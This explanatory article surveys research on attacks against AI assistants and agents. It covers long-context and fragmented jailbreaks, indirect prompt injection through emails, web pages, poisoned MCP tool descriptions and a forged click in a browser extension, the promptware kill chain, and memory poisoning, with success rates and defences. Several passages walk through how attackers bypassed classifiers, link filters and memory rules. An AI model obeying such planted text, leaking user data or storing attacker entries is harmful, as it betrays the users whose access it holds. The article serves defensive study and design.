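Some of the effect may come from length itself. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of material and then asked a harmful question. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless "lorem ipsum" dummy text. When the team varied the number of examples within a given length, success depended mainly on the length.

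Their curves also differed from Anthropic's. Attack success tended to peak at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fall, and rise again near the end of the window. One comparison suggests that safety training may have shifted the vulnerability from harmful examples towards harmless ones. Before instruction training, a Llama model was vulnerable to harmful examples but resistant to harmless ones. Instruction training made it more resistant to the former but less resistant to the latter.

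Kim and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about current products than they sound. The study used 50 harmful questions, mostly on open Llama and Qwen models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. Its main tests also began with an instruction that pushed the model towards misbehaving. With an innocuous instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt came close to its maximum length, so length seems to have weakened models that the instruction was already pushing to misbehave.

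The kind of filler may matter more than they thought. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded harmful requests with harmless text on the same subject. The attack success rate rose from 23.7 to 58.8 percent on a small Llama model but only from 23 to 29 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it fell slightly on Mistral 7B. Irrelevant web code had much less effect than text on the subject. The original many-shot attack also still worked on a model newer than those of 2023, succeeding on half of the 80 requests they put to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

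Filler could work by making the prompt longer or by diluting the harmful part, and the same uncertainty applies to the separate filters that vendors use to screen prompts. *LongGuard* (2026) tests such filters by hiding a passage in up to 32,768 words of neutral text. For comparison, it also fills the same length with copies of one unsafe passage, which removes the dilution.

Agents encounter long contexts even without an attacker. About 280 emails the length of Mr Okafor's would give Dana's assistant 100,000 tokens to read. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents at that length and beyond by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that checks whether an agent will carry out harmful jobs with simulated tools.

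With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 percent to nearly 40 percent at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80 percent and fell sharply, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10 percent in its summary and as half the starting rate in its results. GPT-5's rate was very high and did not fall as the padding grew.

Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm, because long contexts also made agents less capable. Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from 80 to 40 percent. A confused agent may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, or accept a harmful task and fail to complete it. The team also found a small number of cases where an agent refused too late, after it had already looked things up or called other software.

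Hadeliya and colleagues tested only four models, on the easiest version of the tasks. The random tokens used as padding are also unlike the contents of a real mailbox. Both models tested on padding position performed better when the padding came before the task, which is closer to how an assistant accumulates old messages. For a deployer, a refusal rate measured on short prompts may be too high or too low once the context fills up.

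### Requests in pieces

A long context window also lets someone scatter a harmful request across a document. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They inserted the fragments into old books and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to combine the information. As a control, they hid the complete request in the same books. They tested 15 models at three context lengths and counted a response as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim.

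When the request was complete, the average share of safe responses went from 100 percent with no filler to 95 percent at 64,000 tokens. When it was in pieces, the share was already down to 55 percent with no filler, and it fell to 43 percent at 16,000 tokens and 42 percent at 64,000. Most of the damage therefore came from splitting the request, and length added a smaller amount. The averages conceal large differences between models:

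| Model | Complete request, 64,000 tokens | In pieces, no filler | In pieces, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the exception when models received complete requests. It handled all of them safely without filler but only 55 percent at 64,000 tokens, so length alone can make a recent commercial model much less safe. Qwen's model became safer with length when the request was split into pieces.

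The models could usually reassemble the requests. When Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95 percent of them at 64,000 tokens. With harmful requests, its written reasoning suggests that it often failed to recognise the harm in what it had assembled. This failure accounted for 73 percent of its responses at 16,000 tokens with low reasoning effort and 13 percent with high effort. Higher effort also raised the share of safe responses from the larger gpt-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens from 12 to 63 percent, but more reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive.

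The set-up is artificial. The same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, split the requests into fragments and judged the responses. Anyone who can write the fragments already knows the aim, though the finished instructions are just as useful to them. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 pair, are behind the current flagships.

Extra safety training also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer. The better of the two responded safely to 82 percent of requests split into pieces, up from 34 percent for the original model. But it also refused 41 percent of the harmless prompts in a separate test, while the original refused fewer than 2 percent.

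## Tool use: hostile instructions in what a model reads

Many-shot jailbreaking needs a user who wants the harmful answer, whereas an indirect prompt injection comes from an outsider. The hostile text can be in the tools a model uses as well as the data it reads, and the attack may work without user input (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

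### From an email to a stolen contract

Suppose Dana's assistant can read her incoming mail, search the firm's contracts folder and send email without asking first. A competitor of Mr Okafor's wants to see his contract. The attack could run like this:

1. The competitor emails Dana an ordinary question about a garden wall. Below it, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph telling the assistant to find the contract and send it to an address the competitor controls.
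2. Dana asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The wrapper fetches the new messages and adds their text to the context window. Colours don't survive this step, so the model receives the white paragraph along with everything else.
3. The planted paragraph makes a different continuation more likely than a plain summary, namely a tool call that searches the contracts folder. If the model produces that call, the wrapper runs it like any other.
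4. The contract comes back as a tool result. The model produces a second call, which emails it to the competitor.
5. The model writes Dana her summary. The planted paragraph may have told it to leave out the last two steps.

Models ignore most crude attempts, so this attack would usually fail at step 3, but the competitor can try again with almost no effort. Attackers benefit even more on the web, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

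Besides using white lettering, attackers can hide instructions in tiny type. The security company PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type in a web guide for programmers. According to Willison, Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. Attackers can also use parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that about 70 percent of the injections in their survey of the web were in such places.

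### Why access controls don't help

The competitor in this example doesn't have to bypass any access controls, because Dana has allowed the assistant to search the folder and send mail from her account. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its real authority for the wrong party. Willison considers language models extremely vulnerable to this, since they will trust any source that can send them convincing text.

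A stolen password would be easier to deal with, because Dana could change it and her email provider might notice a login from an unfamiliar place. In this attack, the only login is the assistant's own, and the assistant searches folders and sends emails every day.

The wrapper can't determine whose instruction led to a tool call either. The call contains only the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment, and the model has no reliable record of the instruction's source to pass on. The wrapper can enforce a general rule, such as blocking all email to new addresses, but to check whether Dana wanted this particular email sent, it would have to prompt her to confirm.

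### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid combining tools that together give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. The untrusted content can be an image as well as text.

Dana's assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. Her mailbox holds private correspondence, can receive mail from anyone, and can send mail. Suppose the assistant can also edit the calendar and delete files. The table shows what happens if Dana removes one part of the trifecta at a time. In every row, planted text can no longer get Mr Okafor's contract to his competitor.

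| Dana removes | What the assistant still does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Browses the web and sends email, but can't open the firm's mail, files or calendar | A web page gets it to send scam messages from Dana's address |
| Untrusted content | Works on documents the firm wrote itself, and sends email | It emails the wrong file by mistake, with no attacker involved |
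| The way out | Reads mail and contracts, edits the calendar and deletes files, but sends nothing outside the firm | An email gets it to delete the contract, cancel a site visit or put false bank details in Dana's summary |

Removing untrusted content gives the most protection, but it also makes the assistant least useful to Dana, because it can't reschedule Mr Okafor's visit without reading his email. The protection is also easy to undo by accident, since a colleague who saves a supplier's brochure in the folder puts outside text back in the context window.

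An attacker can get data out even when the model can't send messages. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, including one that only loads an image, and so can a link that the user might click. A calendar entry that emails an invitation to its guests could presumably leak data too.

Vendors have nonetheless tended to close the route through which the data left. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. People who connect tools from several suppliers have no single vendor to do this for them.

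The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can do damage without leaking anything. Willison's warning about confused deputies applies more broadly, to any agent that reads untrusted text and has tools that can act for the user. By that standard, the first and third assistants in the table are still unsafe.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, leak a company's data. The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, exploited Copilot's use of retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot first searches that person's mail and documents for relevant passages and adds them to the context window.

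The attacker's email therefore only had to stay in the mailbox until a search returned it. It then entered the context window alongside internal documents, and its hidden instructions directed the model to write private data into the address of a web link. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's server receives that text when anything opens the link. Willison (2025) describes the usual form of the attack, in which the user clicks the link and the attacker reads the data in the server's log. Aim Labs called its version "zero-click" because, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it required no specific user behaviour.

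Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injected instructions, and Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack chained bypasses of both defences. The attack didn't need a tool for sending email, because Copilot only had to write an answer, and an assistant can't sensibly ask permission each time it does that.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings the following month. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained customers' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, but Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen other cases. One of those, listed by Brodt and colleagues, was an August 2024 attack on the same Copilot,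 in which a malicious email led to the theft of login codes.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting tools to AI products. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the user adds that server to an assistant. The server also supplies the tool's description, so whoever writes the description can put text in front of the model in every conversation, even when nobody uses the tool.

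Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated an attack on Cursor, an agent for writing software, through a tool's description. The researchers connected Cursor to a tool that was presented as a way to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to first read two files, one that typically holds credentials for other services and one with the user's private login key. The model was then to pass their contents along in a spare field labelled as a side note, and to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed these instructions.

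Cursor asked for approval before running the tool, but its dialog box showed a simplified version of the call, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key. A user who read the box carefully and clicked "yes" would have thought they were approving only an addition.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to two servers, a trustworthy one that sent email and the malicious one with its adding tool. This time the adding tool's description said that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because the malicious description changes how the agent uses someone else's tool.

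A server can also present a harmless tool description until the user approves it, then change it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an Invariant demonstration that combined this with shadowing. The server first offered a tool that gave a random fact of the day, then changed the tool's description to one that got the assistant to forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number.

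Invariant Labs sells security software for agents, and its notice doesn't say how often the attacks failed. Still, the experiments show convincingly that the route exists, and other developers could repeat them. The company recommended showing users the full descriptions and checking a digital fingerprint of each one to detect any change. The fingerprint would catch a description that turned hostile later, but one that was hostile from the start would go undetected unless somebody read it.

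MCP also makes it easy to assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which had all three parts in one tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser, where the user is often already signed in to email and other accounts. According to Willison, most of Anthropic's August 2025 post announcing a preview dealt with security risks, chiefly prompt injection. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed a different kind of flaw, one that involved no hostile text.

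Because of an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, the extension accepted commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program on the page had sent them. Other browser extensions can run code on the pages a user visits. LayerX, the company that found the flaw, showed that a second extension with no special permissions could therefore give Claude any prompt and get past requests for confirmation.

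In May 2026 Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A page could no longer write Claude's instructions, but it could still start a task through a click on a certain button. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check this mark, so another extension could create the button, pick the Gmail task and click the button itself. Manifold triggered the task with six lines of code and said a one-line check would prevent this. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed that the flaw remained in the version current on 14 July.

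By default, the user had to approve the task in a dialog box before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. It also found a web address that would open Claude's panel with all permission checks off, although only the extension itself could use that address at the time.

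The finding is limited because the attacker first needs the victim to install a rogue extension. Manifold also demonstrated how to start the task but not how to get the victim's mail to the attacker, a step that The Hacker News doesn't describe.

The flaw worked with whichever Claude model the user had selected, so a model trained to resist every injection would have been just as exposed. Manifold still classified it as indirect prompt injection because an attacker triggers a prompt the user didn't choose. That stretches the term, since the flaw is an ordinary programming bug that a code change can fix. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, makes a more useful distinction between bugs that vendors can patch and the authority an agent carries while it works, which patches don't change. Correcting the click handler would leave Claude with the same access to the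 user's mailbox, and a hostile web page could still try to use it.

### Prompt injection as malware

Bruce Schneier and three co-authors, Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi, think the name "prompt injection" has led people to underestimate all this. It suggests a single trick with a single fix, such as a better filter on incoming text. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published in January 2026, they argue that the attacks have come to resemble malware, and they call the hostile prompts "promptware". A kill chain is a security term for the stages an attack goes through, any of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Theirs has seven:

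| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context window | A calendar invitation to a Google Assistant user |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its training or its standing instructions | Role-play in an email worm called Morris II |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to report which files and tools it can reach | A 2024 test attack that chose its next step this way |
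| Persistence | The text survives in a mailbox, a document or the assistant's memory | Morris II emails in the victim's mail archive |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders | ChatGPT reading orders from pages on GitHub |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs or people | Morris II copying itself into outgoing mail |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Theft, payments, or running the attacker's software |

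Attackers can skip or combine stages. Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, uses five of the seven. It arrives as an email, uses role-play to get past an email assistant's restrictions, and stays in the mail archive until the assistant retrieves it. The assistant then leaks data and copies the hostile text into the emails it writes, and those emails infect the assistants that read them.

The stages also help explain why a defence at one point may not hold. Some agents fix their whole plan before they read anything untrusted, so that a hostile document can't add a step. The attack on Google Assistant got around this by leaving an instruction for later. Brodt and colleagues give the example of a command that takes effect when the user says thanks. By then the assistant is handling a new message with the instruction already in its context. The invitation used in this attack led to control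 of smart-home devices and covert video surveillance through Zoom.

The paper classifies 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 had four or more stages. In 2024 it was seven out of twelve, and from 2025 on it was 15 out of 21. None went beyond five. (The totals vary a little within the paper: the abstract counts at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, and the table has 22.)

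Most of this change came between 2023 and 2024, when the products gained features to attack, though Brodt and colleagues read it as steady growth. After that, the share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58 to 71 percent, and the share with five rose only from 25 to 29 percent. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases. Most were apparently demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show more elaborate attacks than earlier papers did, so the figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

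A longer chain doesn't necessarily mean a worse attack, either. In one entry, a malicious MCP server steals users' conversations in only three stages. The forged click in Claude for Chrome would probably not count as promptware, since the definition excludes software exploits that don't start with a prompt. The model is mainly useful to product designers, who can ask what would happen after each defence failed. For example, if an injected email gets past the filter, the assistant might still lack permission to write to the whole address book.

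### What criminals are doing

The most careful evidence from 2026 comes from two scans of the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It then had Gemini judge their purpose and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests to leave the site alone. A few aimed to steal data or delete the reader's files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It reported that malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but not how many there were.

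Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the injections came from a few templates. Besides pranks, the team found attempts to manipulate reputations and to interfere with customer-support agents and hiring systems. When they tried injections on 13 models, even the smaller ones complied at most 8 percent of the time.

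Both scans miss email and private documents, the route that EchoLeak used. For those, most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks and gain from alarming figures:

- Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for human readers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.
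- Proofpoint saw criminals advertising injection tools on closed forums, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month, for prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.
- Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to almost 1 percent of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles.

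Check Point's 1 percent and the academics' one page in 100,000 are compatible because the first counts prompts that passed through a security company's systems and the second counts web pages. A detection is only evidence of an attempt, and some attempts may be customers testing their own defences. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect a market, but not that the tools work.

The clearest example of a criminal campaign also comes from a security vendor, Zscaler. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two operations that the company found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library and used search-engine tricks to rank highly. Hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them steps for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The scheme required only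 an agent that could spend money, not access to private data, and a developer might let an agent spend as little as $3 without asking. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real site.

Zscaler sent its own test agent to the sites, running it with 26 different models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. Mascellino reports payments only by Zscaler's test agent, so it isn't clear whether either site took money from a victim.

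## Memory: attacks that outlast the conversation

A hostile email or web page normally affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads it. With memory poisoning, a single exposure can affect many later conversations.

### How an entry gets in and comes back

In some products, including ChatGPT, the model decides what to save and saves it with a tool call. Others use a separate program, such as the open-source Mem0, which reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping.

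*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four occasions on which an agent saves something to memory. The context window may contain a direct instruction to save it, or the system prompt may tell the agent to keep anything relevant. The agent may also summarise its history when the context window fills up, or write itself a procedure after finishing a new kind of job. An attack has to read like a command only in the first case. In the other three, the agent may save a false statement or a harmful step because it looks useful. Current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, so the agent later treats it as its own knowledge.

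Products also differ in how they retrieve entries. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. ChatGPT puts every saved entry into each new conversation. Mem0 converts entries and requests into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and fetches the entries closest to the request. In the third design, another language model picks the entries that seem relevant.

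If Dana's assistant has saved false bank details from a supplier's document, a product that loads every saved entry will include them in all her conversations. If the product instead searches saved entries by meaning, the details will appear when she mentions the supplier or an invoice, which is when they can do harm. If she pays that supplier twenty times a year, the attacker gets twenty chances a year from one document.

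### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who writes Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory. He had planted entries through a Google document and an uploaded image. His attempts through the browsing tool failed at first, apparently because OpenAI had quietly added protections there, but he got past them a few times. He could plant dozens of false entries at once, and an injection could also delete all of the user's saved memories.

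OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because an outsider was altering data in the user's profile that would affect every later conversation.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a second demonstration, which he sent to OpenAI in June. It combined memory with a leak he had first reported in April 2023, in which ChatGPT sent out conversation text in an image URL. OpenAI began checking these URLs in December 2023, but only in the web version. The macOS app released in 2024 had the same vulnerability.

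Rehberger used a web page to plant a memory in ChatGPT with instructions to load an invisible image whose address contained the user's messages. After the user brought up the page once, the app sent everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered to Rehberger's server, even in new conversations.

OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app stopped images from carrying data out, but a website or document could still write to memory. An attacker could no longer read Dana's conversations this way, but could still plant false bank details. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly. He had earlier urged developers not to let an assistant call tools automatically once untrusted content has entered the conversation.

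### ZombieAgent

By September 2025, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used connectors (links to outside accounts such as Gmail). OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes how it got around both rules.

The first rule worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. A file the user shared in the chat could also still change the memory. Radware's file added two instructions to memory: to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses were in the email, so the rule about addresses in memory didn't stop ChatGPT from opening them. The attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another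 email.

Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without stealing anything, by altering a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. It reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, almost twelve weeks later. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, lists a 100 percent success rate for one version of the attack in its timeline but does not give the number of attempts.

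### Companies that plant recommendations

Rehberger and Radware were testing, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to write to the memory of people's assistants for advertising. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts Microsoft collected contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source.

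Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website and are marketed as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

The button puts the instruction in the user's own message, so a defence that treats only documents and web pages as untrusted would miss it. The user may then get worse advice, and a competitor without such a button may lose customers without knowing why.

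Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had reported earlier in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred.

### Three conditions for success

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. Their attack, which they call "sleeper memory poisoning", succeeds only if the assistant stores the false entry (injection), the entry comes up in a later conversation (retrieval), and the assistant acts on it (use).

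The study used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to plant a false belief about the user, such as a favourite brand or a large debt. In the other 200, it was to change an agent's behaviour lastingly, such as by making it upload every finished file to an outside address.

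All the attacks used the same reusable wording. To find it, the team had one model propose wordings, tested them on a small model, and had the first model criticise the failures. They then used two older Claude models to narrow 30 candidates to one. The table gives the results for models that write their own memories. The last column covers cases where the request was related to the planted entry and the assistant had retrieved it.

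| Model | Stored false beliefs | Stored agent actions | Acted on a retrieved agent entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Storage rates were lower when a separate program wrote the memories, but on every model except Claude they still ranged from 46.5 to 86.4 percent.

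Retrieval of the false entry depended on the subject of the later request. When another model picked the entries, it chose the false one for 90 to 98 percent of related requests and 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that an assistant stores 90 percent of false entries, retrieves 95 percent of those for a related request, and acts on 80 percent of what it retrieves. The attack then succeeds in about 68 percent of cases (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80). If the assistant stored only 5 percent of false entries, the attack would succeed in about 4 percent.

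That covers one later conversation. If *i*, *r* and *u* are the rates for injection, retrieval and use, and each conversation is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* related conversations is:

i × (1 − (1 − r × u)^n)

At the made-up rates, the attack succeeds 89 percent of the time within three conversations, close to the 90 percent of entries that the assistant stored. Storage matters most over time because the attacker may get only one chance to inject an entry, but a stored entry has many chances to be retrieved and used.

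Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded end to end. For related requests, the rate ranged across models from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for false beliefs and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5 percent. Rates measured stage by stage can overstate the end-to-end rate. For agent actions, multiplying GPT-5.4's three stage rates gives 79 percent, but the highest end-to-end rate measured for any model was 66.0 percent.

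OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models since the study. The team also had to rebuild parts of the commercial memory systems from leaked or inferred prompts. To check this set-up, the team took attacks that had already succeeded in it and repeated 25 on each of the real ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. Of these, 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. This is good evidence that the attacks work on real products, but it doesn't show how often they work, because the team only repeated attacks that had already succeeded.

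### Why Claude stored so little

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 entries aimed at agent actions, while GPT-5.4 stored 194. (The paper's results give Sonnet 4.6's rate as 6.5 percent, which would be 13 entries.) The final wording of the attack was the one that worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the attack wasn't tuned only to other companies' models.

Part of the gap seems to come from training. When attacks failed, Claude more often openly refused to save the entry, while other models tended to ignore the request. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran models inside imitations of one another's products. Claude still resisted most entries aimed at agent actions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its resistance comes partly from the model itself.

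The success of these attacks also depends on the product around the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in an OpenAI-style set-up but much less in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Dash and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran one model, gpt-oss-120b, in two open-source agents. OpenClaw stored 34 percent of the planted entries on average, and Hermes 67 percent. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search for an entry. Combining storage and later use for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes.

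Claude was much less cautious about an entry once it was in memory. It acted on 60 percent of the retrieved entries aimed at agent actions and 69 percent of those aimed at false beliefs. GPT-5.4's rate for false beliefs was 42 percent. A model that questions an outside document may still trust a note that looks like its own, so an attack that gets into memory is much less likely to be stopped afterward.

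### What happens as memory fills up

In *Hidden in Memory*, half the later requests were about the same subject as the planted entry. Real users ask about many things, and their assistants keep adding entries that compete with the false one. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned entries through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. They compared five open-source memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

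When all the tasks came from one field, four of the systems stored at least part of the hostile text about 98 percent of the time. Mem0 stored it 61 percent of the time, perhaps because it extracts facts and discards the rest. Depending on the system, the text changed the agent's behaviour in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks. Tuning the wording to each system raised this to between 9 and 46 percent.

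The attack weakened when the team mixed fields and first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. It then affected at most 5.3 percent of tasks, and none for a system called Letta. These rates are close to what Pulipaka and colleagues found for unrelated requests, and far below their headline results. But each sequence had about 22 task sessions on average, which gave the attack many chances to work. With Memora, the most affected system, the hostile text changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 45 percent of sequences.

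A user who finds a false entry may also have trouble removing it. When an agent acts on one, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. With the tuned attacks on tasks from one field, 37 to 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these later copies. If Dana's assistant has already used the false bank details, deleting the original entry might leave them in its notes on past payments.

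### Blocking bad entries, and what that costs

MemoryDojo tested no defences. One simple defence is a warning in the system prompt against forming memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write such warnings, which cut the storage of false beliefs on GPT-5.5 from 99.8 to 1.2 percent. The models still saved things when users asked them to. But when the team redesigned the attack with the defence in place, the storage rate rose from 1.2 to 15.2 percent on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2 to 64.6 percent on Kimi K2.6.

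Another option is to judge each entry before saving it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, first attacked five memory agents through emails and calendar invitations. About 98 percent of the hostile entries got into memory, and about 60 percent later took effect. They then tried saving policies of increasing strictness. In the middle one, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on usefulness (*u*), trust (*r*), origin (*o*) and type (*t*). An instruction has a type score of 1 and a plain fact has 0. The policy saves the entry only if both of these hold:

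0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4

t × (1 − o) < 0.6

An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. If it contains an instruction, the second formula gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the policy rejects the instruction. False bank details in the same email count as a fact, so the second formula gives zero whatever the origin score. If the judge rates them essential for later use (*u* = 1) but completely untrustworthy (*r* = 0), the first formula gives 0.6, and the policy saves them. In the tests, this policy still admitted at least 70 percent of politely worded attacks on the GPT and Gemini models.

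The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything that could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. It admitted 15 percent of attacks on average with the three stronger models, but 77 percent with a small Llama model that handled the checklist badly. Torres and colleagues then added a second screen at retrieval, and the overall attack success rate fell below 12 percent on the stronger models and to 20 percent on Llama. For the one agent they report in detail, answer quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the strictest policy or the screen. However, the test covered a simulated week, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

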